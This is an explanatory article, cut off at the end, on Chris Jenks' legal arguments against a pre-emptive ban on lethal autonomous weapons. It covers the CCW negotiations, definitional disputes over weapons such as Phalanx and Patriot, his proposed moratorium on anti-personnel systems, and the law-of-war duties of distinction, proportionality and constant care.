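# Chris Jenks' legal arguments against banning lethal autonomous weapons

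## Who is Chris Jenks, and what ban does he oppose?

Chris Jenks is an American law professor and former US Army lawyer who works on the law governing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Once activated, these weapons select and engage targets without further human intervention. Jenks opposes an outright ban on them but does not advocate their use, and he has proposed a moratorium on those designed primarily to kill people.

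Jenks' objection to a ban dates from July 2013, when a Russian news site interviewed him. SMU's *Skynet is already here*, an English summary from Southern Methodist University in Dallas, where he had taught since 2012, quotes him as saying, "I am not advocating their use, but I object to an outright ban." In *False Rubicons, Moral Panic, & Conceptual Cul-De-Sacs*, Jenks (2016) attacked the reasoning of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition behind the call for a ban, and proposed a moratorium instead. Much of his argument depends on a disagreement among governments, campaigners and lawyers over whether weapons already in service count as LAWS.

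### Career

Jenks graduated from West Point and served as a US Army infantry officer from 1992 to 1998, with deployments to Kuwait and Bosnia. He then earned a law degree and became a judge advocate, or military lawyer. His posting to Mosul, Iraq, in 2004 and 2005 bears most directly on his later work. According to his CV, he was chief legal adviser there to a brigade of more than 4,000 soldiers, advising on artillery, close air support and direct fire during fighting in a city of two million people. He headed the Army's international law branch at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2012, then joined SMU's law school in 2012.

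Jenks spent six months in Melbourne in 2015 on a Fulbright grant, studying how new technology affects accountability in war. He told SMU that when an ordinary air strike kills civilians, law and state practice provide a framework for deciding whether someone is criminally liable. When the strike is autonomous, the people who might be liable include the commander, the software designer and a programmer who "may have entered the wrong line of code two years prior". The Campaign lists nearly the same people and treats this as a reason for a ban. Jenks wanted lawyers to work through such questions "before they inevitably arise", which suggests he already assumed the weapons were coming.

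In April 2016, Jenks spoke at the international talks in Geneva as an independent expert, on a panel about a working definition of LAWS. In 2017 and 2018, he took leave from SMU to serve as Special Counsel to the General Counsel of the Department of Defense. According to his American Law Institute biography, he sat twice on the US delegation to the same talks while in that post.

Most of what Jenks wrote against the ban predates his government job representing the United States. This includes the 2013 interview, several 2016 posts for the national security law blog Just Security, a 2016 book chapter on what he called the distraction of full autonomy, and *False Rubicons*, published on 15 December 2016. A second long article, *The Gathering Swarm*, appeared in 2017, the year he went to the Pentagon. In December 2018 he and Rain Liivoja published a post on the duty of "constant care" toward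 civilians, and in January 2020 he testified on autonomous weapons before the Helsinki Commission, a US body concerned with European security. He made these arguments after twenty years in the Army, and he has since gone back to work for it. Lawfare's *Chris Jenks* page gives his present post as senior law of war advisor to The Judge Advocate General, the Army's top lawyer. Texas Tech University's *Chris Jenks* biography lists both the Army post and a professorship at SMU, while SMU's *Chris Jenks* page lists him as a research professor among its visiting faculty.

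### What the Campaign asks for

Seven non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012, and it went public in London on 23 April 2013. By then nine groups sat on its steering committee, with Human Rights Watch as the first coordinator. Several of them had worked on the treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and they learned from the landmine case to act before the harm occurs.

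The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons in its launch statement, which appears as Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013). The Campaign wants an international treaty to impose the ban, alongside national laws and other measures. Human Rights Watch (2017) repeated the demand in the same terms.

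Human Rights Watch (2013) described fully autonomous weapons as "potential future weapons" that could select and attack targets without any human intervention. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, speaking for the Campaign at the launch, described computer-directed systems that "once launched can identify targets and attack them without further human involvement". Sharkey's description isn't limited to future weapons, so read literally, it could include some that armies already own. Jenks' objection starts from this possibility.

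The Campaign argued that robots could not comply with the laws of war because they would lack the human judgment needed to tell soldiers from civilians and to weigh the harm of an attack. It also argued that it would be unclear who was answerable for the robots' actions, that one country's deployment would push others to follow, and that governments might go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers. Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, gave the underlying moral argument at the launch, saying that letting machines make life-or-death decisions on the battlefield crosses a fundamental line. Unlike the argument about compliance, this objection applies however well the machines perform.

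Much of this came from *Losing Humanity*, a report that Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic released in November 2012. Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch called the directive in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, because for up to ten years the department could generally develop or use fully autonomous systems only if they delivered non-lethal force. But senior officials could waive the restriction, and Human Rights Watch wanted a permanent ban.

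A third proposal came from Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In 2013 he called for a moratorium, which states could lift once they knew more, rather than the prohibition the Campaign was asking for. Jenks later adopted Heyns' idea of a moratorium but proposed it for a narrower class of weapons.

### The rules that already apply

Any argument about a new ban has to start from the existing law of war, also called international humanitarian law (IHL) or the law of armed conflict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2017) explained that three basic rules regulate how a party to a conflict may conduct its attacks. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out these rules. They are also customary law in both civil wars and wars between states.

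Distinction requires a force to aim its attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Suppose a patrol comes under fire from a farmhouse. The soldiers may shoot back at the gunman in the window, but not at the farmer in the next field. If the gunman drops his rifle and surrenders, they may no longer shoot him.

Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", in the words of the ICRC handout on the subject. A lone sniper on the roof of an apartment block is a lawful target, but a commander who flattens the block with forty families inside to kill the sniper breaks the rule. The harm and the advantage are both forecasts, and no formula converts civilian lives into military advantage, so someone has to judge at the time whether the harm would be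 excessive.

Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians even when the attack passes the other two tests. A commander attacking a bridge that carries enemy supplies might strike at three in the morning, when no commuters are crossing, and use a smaller bomb to spare the houses on the bank. If a bus turns onto the bridge at the last minute, the crew may have to hold off.

The Swedish organisation Diakonia lists the rules for a single strike in order. The attacker first needs a lawful target, and without one, proportionality is not considered. The expected harm must then not be disproportionate, and the attacker must take all feasible precautions. If new information suggests that the target is unlawful or the expected harm disproportionate, the attacker must suspend the strike. This last requirement is hard to meet with a weapon that nobody can call back after launch,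 whether or not it chooses its own target.

The Campaign holds that a machine could not make these judgments. In the 2013 interview, Jenks thought it at least possible that autonomous systems would some day tell combatants from civilians more accurately than people do, and from farther away. Neither side could test its prediction, because nobody had built the advanced systems they had in mind.

### The treaty where states took up the question

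The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in October 1980 and which entered into force in December 1983. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the convention is meant to ban or restrict specific weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. It contains only general provisions. The prohibitions are in separate protocols, five so far, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war.

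Any party may propose a further protocol, so the CCW could in principle produce a ban on LAWS. There is a precedent for a pre-emptive ban, since a 1995 CCW protocol prohibited lasers designed to cause permanent blindness before anyone had used them in war. That ban was easier to define in one respect, because the protocol could identify the weapon by the injury it was designed to inflict, whereas autonomy describes only how a weapon picks its target.

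The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision, as Jenks explained in Just Security's *What to Expect from Next Week’s Fifth CCW Review Conference* (2016). The practical argument for consensus is that it keeps the main military powers in the negotiations. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so one that those powers refused to join would not limit their arsenals. States that lose patience can conclude a treaty outside the CCW, as they did with the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008.

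### The talks from 2013 to 2016

The subject was new to the CCW. At the review conference of 2011, Human Rights Watch (2016) recalled, it believed that not one government or organisation had mentioned autonomous weapons. Events then moved quickly by the standards of disarmament diplomacy:

- April 2013: the Campaign launches in London.
- May 2013: the UN Human Rights Council opens the session at which Heyns is due to present his report.
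- Later in 2013: the CCW's parties agree on a mandate to discuss LAWS.
- 2014 and 2015: the parties hold two informal meetings of experts, a week each.
- 11–15 April 2016: a third informal meeting, the one Jenks addressed, recommends that the parties consider setting up a formal group.
- 12–16 December 2016: the CCW's Fifth Review Conference creates that group, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

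After three years of meetings, governments had still not defined the weapons under discussion. Jenks and Chris Ford, reporting on the April session in Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016), wrote that delegates argued less about how to define autonomy than about whether to define it at all. Some governments wanted at least a clarification. Others, along with a number of civil society groups, feared that seeking an agreed definition would slow the process further. That fear was reasonable in a body that needs consensus, but the lack of a definition left the Campaign asking for a ban on a category whose limits the states had not agreed. Most governments favoured "meaningful human control" over the weapons, a phrase they also left undefined, while the United States kept to "appropriate human judgment", the language of its 2012 directive.

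Russia's position was the main uncertainty before the December conference. In April, one of its representatives had warned that it might withdraw from the consensus if the new group became more than a place for discussion. In October, another told the UN General Assembly that Russia had "major doubts" about creating the group at all. The CCW also had a deficit of roughly $163,000 at the end of November, and 54 of its 123 parties still owed contributions.

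The decision came on the last day, 16 December. In Just Security's *CCW Review Conference* (2016), Jenks attributed the outcome to Russia abstaining. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) gave the GGE ten days of meetings in 2017, chaired by Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India. The Campaign called ten days "the bare minimum required to demonstrate credible progress". Five more states called for a ban during the week, bringing the total to 16, about 13 percent of the CCW's parties.

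The change from informal meetings to a GGE shifted the work from listening to outside experts toward discussion among governments, but it did not commit them to a treaty. The group's task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Jenks observed that this wording was so loose that almost anything could fall inside or outside it. An earlier GGE had the authority to negotiate a text and produced the CCW's protocol on explosive remnants of war. The parties did not give the new group that authority.

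## Why does Jenks reject the proposed ban, and what would he put in its place?

Jenks blamed the Campaign for the lack of progress in Geneva. He argued that it had asked governments to outlaw a class of weapons without being able to say which existing weapons belonged to it. He wanted a moratorium instead of a ban, and it would exempt missile defences.

### The argument of *False Rubicons*

Jenks located the real concern in a weapon's ability to choose targets and fire at them without human intervention. Few people object to a drone that plots its own course or diagnoses its own faults. Diplomats call selecting and engaging targets the critical functions, and UNODA (2016), the UN's disarmament office, listed them first among the concepts that Jenks' panel was to refine in Geneva that April. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign, wrote its account of the meeting.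 Her *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016) records that Jenks urged states to concentrate on the critical functions and called attempts to quantify levels of autonomy "unhelpful".

Jenks also points out that armed forces have used weapons that perform these functions since 1980. In *Moral Panic and Conceptual Paradoxes*, the University of Oxford's summary of a talk he gave there, he counted more than 30 militaries with such weapons, all of them defensive and anti-materiel (meant to hit objects), and said they had caused little controversy. One example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980 and shoots at whatever has got past a ship's other defences. *Typology of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a chapter of a Leiden University dissertation, quotes the Navy's description of the gun as performing "its own search, detect, evaluation, track, engage and kill assessment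 functions".

If the Campaign wants to ban only weapons that are "fully autonomous" in some sense that no current weapon meets, it is asking states to prohibit things that do not exist and may never exist. If it wants to ban weapons that select and engage targets on their own, the ban would cover some existing weapons, and Jenks complained that the Campaign could not specify which ones. He thought the talks had stagnated as a result.

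The three phrases in his title correspond to parts of this argument. "Moral panic" is his name for the alarm that the Campaign raised, with its visions of killer robots, to start a discussion and then secure a ban. Crossing the Rubicon, the river Julius Caesar led his army over in 49 BC, means passing a point of no return. Campaigners speak of a fundamental line that machines must not cross, but if ships' guns crossed it in 1980, it is a false Rubicon. The debate is a conceptual cul-de-sac, or dead end, because nobody can identify the weapons to be banned.

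Moral panic is the easiest of the three to test. If the Campaign's vocabulary produced the alarm, people should react more strongly to "killer robots" than to a neutral term. In a survey of Americans reported on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, 500 people answered a question about "autonomous weapons" and another 500 answered the same question about "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference, and a majority opposed the weapons either way. This is evidence against the label creating the opposition, but it doesn't rule out a broader effect of films and campaign imagery, which both groups had presumably seen.

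### People and machines as one system

Jenks also rejects the idea that a weapon either has autonomy or lacks it. In a set of slides, *Human Placebos & The Path to Offensive Autonomous Weapons*, he called autonomy "not binary", separated it from artificial intelligence, and described it as a capability of a larger system that combines human and machine abilities. For example, the crew of a ship decide when to switch on its gun and can order it to stop, while the gun tracks and fires faster than people can. Asking whether the gun alone is autonomous ignores the crew's decisions, which also help determine whom it might kill.

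Human Rights Watch had sorted weapons differently in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, whose scheme IFAR's *Autonomy of Weapon Systems* summarises. A weapon with a human "in the loop" uses force only on a human command. One with a human "on the loop" is supervised by an operator who can override it. In the third group, the human is out of the loop. Human Rights Watch counted this group as fully autonomous, along with weapons supervised so little that the operator was effectively absent. It treated Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome as automatic defences, a step towards autonomy.

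So the Campaign's founders did have a category for existing weapons, and Jenks' charge that they could not distinguish them is too strong if it means they never tried. But the boundary they drew is hard to maintain. A sailor with a few seconds to override a gun that is already firing is on the loop in name only, so by Human Rights Watch's own reasoning about token supervision, the gun might count as fully autonomous.

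Jenks' criticism is easier to sustain against the second document he treated as a primary source for the Campaign, the 2013 report by Christof Heyns. Heyns defined lethal autonomous robotics in nearly the same words Jenks uses for LAWS. He wanted states to halt their "testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use" (Common Dreams, 2013). Heyns's report also gave examples of fully or semi-autonomous weapons that countries had already developed, including Phalanx. Read literally, his proposal would have required navies to stop using guns they had relied on for thirty years, which he almost certainly did not intend.

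### The Patriot and South African deaths

Jenks used accidents to show that existing weapons matter. In the 2013 interview he described two aircraft shot down by Patriot, the American air defence missile system, and a "robot cannon" that killed nine South African soldiers. The facts differ somewhat from the SMU summary, in ways that affect what the cases prove.

That summary wrongly places Patriot's shootdowns of an American and a British aircraft in different Gulf wars. Both happened in the 2003 war, as Bode and Watts record in *Meaning-less human control*, their study of 28 air defence systems. In March a Patriot battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado, killing its crew of two, and in April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Inverse's *Does the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Ignore Killer Robots?* attributes the loss of the Tornado to a glitch that made the system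 mistake the jet for a missile. The British military inquiry also found that the Patriot crew had checked for an identification signal, received none, and launched in what they took to be self-defence.

A person therefore took part in the decision to fire at the Tornado, which makes the incident an awkward example of a weapon acting without human intervention. It better illustrates Jenks' other claim, that autonomy belongs to people and machines together. The machine classified the target, and the crew, with very little time, acted on that classification. Bode and Watts argue that automation in the critical functions of air defences has, under some conditions, eroded human control over particular decisions to use force. Jenks cites the long record of these weapons as largely uncontroversial, but on their evidence it is a reason for concern.

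The South African gun is weaker evidence. It was an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun, and it killed the nine soldiers during a training exercise at Lohatla in October 2007, not in armed conflict. Early press reports suggested a software fault, but the official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. A gun that swings round and fires because a part has broken has not selected anyone, and the same thing could happen to a weapon with no autonomy.

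### Would the ban cover Patriot?

Jenks told Inverse that automated defences such as Patriot fit the working definition of LAWS. Wareham replied that Patriot was "absolutely not" within the proposed ban. She said governments would decide the definitions and whether to ban the weapons. Her reply excludes Patriot but leaves governments to decide what the ban would cover in general, which is roughly what Jenks had been complaining about.

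Peter Asaro, another advocate of a ban, explained in Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020) why the Campaign was not trying to ban missile defences. He conceded that one could argue that they have the capacities in question, but said that they are primarily anti-missile, not anti-personnel, and do not target vehicles. This criterion is close to Jenks' own, but it does not settle how to treat other existing weapons. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) surveyed robotic sentry guns, guided munitions and loitering weapons as well as air defences.

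Human Rights Watch had meanwhile moved to a test based on control. Its 2016 report *The Dangers of Killer Robots and the Need for a Preemptive Ban* describes weapons that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control over individual attacks". Asaro's exclusion depends on what the weapon hits rather than what the operator does, so the two tests can conflict. A ship's gun in automatic mode passes Asaro's test but may fail Human Rights Watch's, because nobody approves each burst.

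Governments mostly agreed with the Campaign that LAWS did not yet exist. Wareham listed sixteen states that affirmed this in April 2016, including the United States, Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom. Much of their disagreement with Jenks is over definitions. The British definition required a machine able to understand a commander's "higher level intent", a standard no weapon of 2016 came near, and the British delegation added that existing highly automated weapons should stay out of the discussion. The American definition covers weapons that select and engage targets after activation, which includes Phalanx.

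Ban supporters noticed that the high standard suited some states. Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom suspected some delegations of defining the weapons so futuristically that the definition would never cover their own programmes. In *What we talk about when we talk about autonomous weapons*, Acheson (2016) thought the issue was already clear after three years of talks. India called the proposed definitions "self-serving". Jenks himself spoke to Inverse of "willful confusion" among states that would rather appear to seek an agreement than reach one. If he is right, the Campaign's vagueness is not solely to blame for the stalemate. States that wanted no treaty benefited from the confusion, and the CCW's consensus rule would have let them block a clear proposal too.

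### Does a ban need a definition first?

The United Kingdom put Jenks' objection most bluntly in April 2016, when it said that "it is too soon to ban something we cannot define". Gro Nystuen, a Norwegian lawyer who sat on the same panel as Jenks, told delegates that negotiators usually define a weapon at the end of negotiations, and that some weapons treaties never fully define their subject. Egypt's delegate asked why it should be difficult to ban the weapons before they existed, if everyone agreed that they did not yet exist.

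The history of cluster munitions supports Nystuen. In 2007 a group of states committed to prohibiting cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm" to civilians, before agreeing which ones those were. The final text of 2008 defined them and exempted certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which had to be able to detect and engage a single target. States can also ban weapons that already exist. When they outlawed anti-personnel mines in 1997, armies held millions of them.

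The comparison is limited, though, because everyone at the cluster munition talks could point to existing weapons and argue about which to keep, while governments at the LAWS talks disagreed about whether any LAWS existed. A government can agree to negotiate a ban despite that disagreement, but it can't work out what it would be giving up, and a military power will want to know that before it signs. Jenks told Inverse that a narrower definition might make a ban more attractive, or else make it harder for states to stay out without revealing their intentions.

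Jenks' own proposal needs a definition of lethal autonomous weapons as much as the Campaign's does. According to Reaching Critical Will's *From killer robots to incendiary weapons*, an account of the preparatory talks in September 2016, proposals for a ban and for a moratorium both require one. The Netherlands later proposed a definition that, as The Cipher Brief reported, would cover weapons that select targets matching preset criteria in an attack that people cannot stop after launch. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the right definition depends on what one is worried about, which for the Dutch was losing the ability to intervene and for Jenks was machines that target people.

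### The moratorium on weapons that target people

Jenks' moratorium would apply to LAWS designed primarily to target personnel. It has the advantage of matching how states already behave, since *The Gathering Swarm* (Jenks, 2017) describes most existing LAWS as defensive and anti-materiel. A government could accept the moratorium without scrapping its missile defences. In Geneva, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist on Jenks' panel, similarly proposed a definition limited to weapons that select human targets, and Japan's definition covered force against a human target. Switzerland preferred a definition that included attacks on property.

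Four weapons show how the tests differ. The last is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles until its sensors find a target, and then dives into it.

| Weapon | Does it select and engage on its own? | Does the Campaign's ban cover it? | Does Jenks' moratorium cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's anti-missile gun | Yes, in automatic mode | No, by Asaro's reasoning | No |
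| Patriot | Yes in automatic mode, arguable when the crew launch | No, according to Wareham | No |
| Border sentry gun | Only if it can fire without an operator's approval | Yes, if it can | Yes, if it can |
| Loitering munition that hits crewed vehicles | Yes, unless an operator picks the target | Probably | Unclear |

Even the weapons in the first two rows are hard to classify. Phalanx and Patriot engage aircraft as well as missiles, and aircraft usually have people in them, so these weapons are anti-materiel only if the pilot is treated as incidental to the plane.

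The sentry gun is the clearest case for Jenks' moratorium, because it is designed to shoot people. South Korea and Israel have placed such guns on their borders, according to *Typology of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. But whether a sentry gun counts as a LAWS may depend on its software settings. If an operator must approve each shot, the gun falls outside the definition. A software change that removes the operator would bring it within the definition, and an inspector would see no difference.

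The loitering munition is the hardest case because it is designed to destroy vehicles but also kills whoever is inside. The published abstract of *False Rubicons* refers to weapons *designed* primarily to target personnel, whereas the Oxford summary refers to weapons whose primary *use* is to target personnel. If an army bought the munition to attack tanks but used it mostly against trucks full of infantry, a moratorium based on use would cover it and one based on design would not. A state that wanted to keep the weapon would therefore choose the wording based on design.

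An example Jenks gave in 2013 has the same difficulty. He thought an autonomous anti-submarine weapon would raise less concern because there are practically no civilian submarines. His reason concerns danger to civilians, but a moratorium on targeting personnel depends on whether the weapon targets people, and a torpedo that sinks a submarine may drown a hundred sailors.

Campaigners object to stopping at anti-personnel weapons. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argues for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people but stresses that this would not be enough to address the other urgent concerns. A munition that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, for instance, kills civilians without having targeted a person. Wareham objected on tactical grounds, telling Inverse that partial bans can distract and become "rabbit holes you go down and you never come out of again". Inverse's reporter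 added that Jenks agreed with her, which is hard to reconcile with his own partial proposal.

### Heyns, Jenks and the Red Cross

In 2013 Jenks called a ban "unrealistic, belated and short-sighted", and objected that it did not account for how often human judgment fails in targeting. SMU presented these remarks as a response to Heyns, whose appeal its summary described first as a "global ban" and then as a moratorium. Heyns had asked for a halt until an international conference could develop rules. Three years later Jenks also proposed a halt. He may have come to accept the idea of a moratorium, or he may have objected only to the breadth of what Heyns and the Campaign wanted to stop. His 2013 remarks fit either reading. "Belated" is a much stronger objection to a halt on every weapon that selects and engages targets than to one limited to weapons that hunt people, because few of those existed.

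The ICRC later came closest to Jenks' line when, in May 2021, it called on states to adopt new binding rules, including a prohibition on autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against persons. The phrase "designed or used" covers both versions of Jenks' test, so the army with the anti-tank munition could not use it against infantry on foot. Soldiers inside a truck remain a difficult case, because the weapon is aimed at the truck.

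The two proposals have little else in common. The ICRC wants a lasting prohibition, largely because it objects on ethical grounds to letting a machine process decide who dies, while Jenks wanted a moratorium that states could agree on because they could tell what it covered. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and restrict all the rest, for instance by confining them to targets that are military by nature and limiting how long and over how large an area they operate. A navy could keep its anti-missile gun under those rules, but with legal limits on its use that Jenks' moratorium would not impose.

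## Does the law of war already govern autonomous weapons, or is a human-control rule needed?

Governments at the Geneva talks agree that the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether it is enough. In September 2018 the GGE affirmed by consensus ten "possible guiding principles", the first of which was that this law continues to apply fully to all weapons systems. The United States and Russia oppose a new treaty because they think existing law suffices, according to a Reuters report that ThePrint carried in March 2026. Jenks doesn't fully share that view, since his moratorium would itself be a new rule. But he questioned whether people will always apply the law better than machines, and whether governments that call for human control mean the same thing by it.

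### Distinction and proportionality

In 2013, Jenks argued against a ban partly because people make mistakes when they choose targets. According to the SMU summary, he borrowed a remark from Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution that people, not lethal robots, did the killing in the Second World War, Rwanda and Cambodia. He thought that machines better at distinction might one day kill fewer civilians.

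Rwanda and Cambodia are poor examples of targeting error. The killers there knew that many of their victims were civilians and meant to kill them, so a more accurate weapon would not have helped. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) gives a reason to prefer human soldiers: they may turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, and a machine would not. Jenks' point is stronger for honest mistakes, such as when a tired soldier shoots at a car because it did not slow down.

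Human Rights Watch accepted that sensors would improve but argued that distinction also requires reading people's intentions. A man walking toward a checkpoint with a rifle may be about to shoot, but he may also be a shepherd who carries a gun against wolves or a fighter coming to surrender. A soldier judges from the man's face, voice and movements, and from knowing how frightened people behave. Human Rights Watch doubted that programmers could give a machine this ability, especially for wars where fighters hide their identity.

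In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller replied that the law seldom requires anyone to judge what another person is thinking. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whether or not he wants to fight, and he has not surrendered until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. A machine might learn to recognise such signs. Heller admits exceptions, such as two boys playing with toy guns, and these are more common when fighters wear no uniform. He thinks machines may soon outperform soldiers in the air and at sea, but perhaps not for decades, if ever, in close urban fighting.

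Jenks's slides gave a similar order, listing water first, then high altitude, then land, and described the weapons' development as "inversely related to risk of civilian harm." Human Rights Watch doubted that armies would use the weapons only where there were few civilians. It recalled that defenders of cluster munitions used to describe a strike on a lone target in an empty desert, but that the weapons were widely used in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This history is good evidence against trusting an army to restrict a weapon that works anywhere. It is weaker evidence against the anti-submarine weapon Jenks mentioned, which cannot be used in a town.

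Heller would allow an autonomous weapon only where it complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation, and would make the state prove it. One of his critics, Marta Bo, questioned how anyone could make the comparison without statistics on human errors in targeting. Heller answered that psychologists have studied decisions under stress and that armies know how accurately their soldiers shoot. Those figures are useful, but they don't provide the error rate for real attacks that Jenks' comparison needs.

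Proportionality is harder for a machine to judge. Suppose an enemy radar stands beside a clinic. Destroying the radar has great military value if bombers are due tonight and very little if a ceasefire starts at noon. A machine might estimate how many people are in the clinic, but a person would have to supply the radar's military value, which may change while the machine is in the air. The usual legal test is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack. Human Rights Watch argued that this test requires ethical judgment about unforeseen situations, which programmers could not supply beforehand. In the 2013 interview, Jenks predicted better distinction but made no such prediction about proportionality.

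### What the machine does and what the commander must judge

The law of war places its duties on people, though both sides often discuss whether a machine could "comply with the law". Richard Moyes of Article 36, the British group that coined "meaningful human control", made this point in a paper for the April 2016 talks. He wrote that machines don't apply legal rules but carry out a process, such as firing at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle, and that a commander has to anticipate the results when judging whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of December 2025, also places the duty on the humans who use the weapon.

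Jenks' 2013 argument concerns the machine's accuracy. Human Rights Watch addressed that too, but it also argued that the commander would know too little at launch. He would have to rely on the manufacturer's and programmer's predictions of how the weapon would behave later, in conditions that none of them had seen. It therefore held that deciding to deploy such a weapon is not equivalent to deciding to attack.

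The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target when an army uses it to move troops. The army then returns it to civilian use. A weapon sent to find that bus could identify it perfectly and still kill civilians. Better recognition would not help, because the commander's information is out of date.

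The American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, denies that existing law requires human judgment in selecting and attacking targets. In his view, the rules on precautions require an analysis but do not specify who or what must perform it, and the standard should be the "best application possible" rather than the "best application humanly possible". Yet those rules bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Jensen includes officers who order autonomous weapons into battle in that group. Moyes also reads the phrase as referring to people. Jensen and Moyes disagree about how long before a strike a person may finish judging it. Accuracy also matters to that question, because a commander can more safely predict how a weapon will perform if it has done well in realistic tests.

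### The duty of constant care

In December 2018, Jenks and the legal scholar Rain Liivoja discussed military machines in general, not just weapons, in *Machine Autonomy and the Constant Care Obligation*, a post on an ICRC blog that gave their own views. They defined machine autonomy as the capacity to carry out tasks "without the need for real-time input or direction from a human operator". This is much broader than the definition of LAWS. It covers a drone that lands or refuels itself, even if a person fires its missiles, and some equipment that engineers would call automatic rather than autonomous.

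They applied this definition to Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I, which requires that in military operations "constant care shall be taken to spare the civilian population", along with individual civilians and civilian objects. The rest of Article 57 deals with attacks, but this paragraph refers to military operations, which the ICRC's commentary takes to include any movements or manoeuvres that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. On this reading, the people who plan and drive a shipment of shells to an artillery battery must take constant care, even though they aren't attacking anyone.

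Jenks and Liivoja took their example from a demonstration of driverless resupply vehicles involving the British Army. Constant care would first affect how engineers design such a vehicle and how far commanders rely on it. The vehicle should avoid hitting people and buildings, and an unmanned aircraft should not crash into a village because it has lost its link to the operator. The International Law Association's study group described constant care as an obligation of conduct, which requires diligence in reducing risk. One accident would therefore not prove a breach, though sending out trucks with untested brakes might.

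Jenks and Liivoja wrote that if driverless vehicles became less likely to hit civilians than remotely piloted ones, states that had driverless vehicles would arguably at some point be obliged to use them.

Suppose an army's supply trucks cover 10 million kilometres a year through inhabited areas, and remotely piloted trucks injure four civilians per million kilometres, or 40 a year. The first driverless trucks injure six per million, or 60 a year, so the duty of constant care counts against using them. A later model injures one per million, or 10 a year. An army that had this model but kept using remotely piloted trucks would need a good reason for accepting 30 avoidable injuries a year. If the new trucks injured 39 people a year instead of 40, few lawyers would find a duty to switch. Jenks and Liivoja did not say how large the difference must be.

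An unsigned comment below the post points out that Article 57 is titled "Precautions in attack", so its first paragraph may only put distinction into practice for attacks and have no bearing on a supply truck. The wording favours Jenks and Liivoja, because the drafters wrote "military operations" in the first paragraph and "attack" in others. Jensen also accepts the wider scope. He was one of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law on cyber operations, and reports that they unanimously extended constant care to hostile cyber operations.

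The commenter also argues that states are more likely to accept a duty to use the safest equipment they already own than a duty to acquire something better. In the invented case, an army with enough new trucks for a fifth of its mileage would have to use them, preferably on the most crowded roads, but would not have to buy more. If every road were equally dangerous, this would reduce injuries from 40 to 34. The argument is consistent with what Jenks and Liivoja claimed, since they limited the duty to states that have such vehicles and left open whether states must acquire them. But it allows a state to avoid the duty by never buying the safer trucks.

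Jenks and Liivoja also warned that a future CCW protocol could forbid some autonomous functions while Additional Protocol I required others. The conflict they described is more a tension than a contradiction, because a protocol limited to the critical functions would forbid a machine to choose its targets but still let it steer around a child. They themselves thought that navigation had no place in a CCW treaty.

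The two treaties would directly contradict each other if machines became safer than people at choosing targets and the duty to use the safer method extended to attacks. States that had joined both might then have to use a weapon that one of them prohibited. Jenks and Liivoja did not draw this conclusion in the post, but it follows if Jenks' 2013 prediction comes true. The drafters of a ban would have to decide whether to allow for this possibility, and Campaign supporters who object to machines making life-and-death decisions at all would say no.

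The United States has signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, so Article 57(1) does not bind it as a treaty obligation. It does accept a duty to take feasible precautions for civilians, which Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, listed in 2019 among the aims of law of war treaties. Ney also argued that states should not stigmatise new technologies that could improve compliance with the law. His argument supports leaving states free to use autonomy, while Jenks and Liivoja raised the possibility that states could be obliged to use it. Even if courts and governments accepted their broad reading of Article 57(1), it would bind the US military only if it were also customary law.

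### Meaningful human control

Moyes' case for a human-control rule rests on two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer tells him to, without understanding the situation, does not control the weapon in any real sense. "Meaningful" stands for whatever more is needed, and Moyes proposed four elements:

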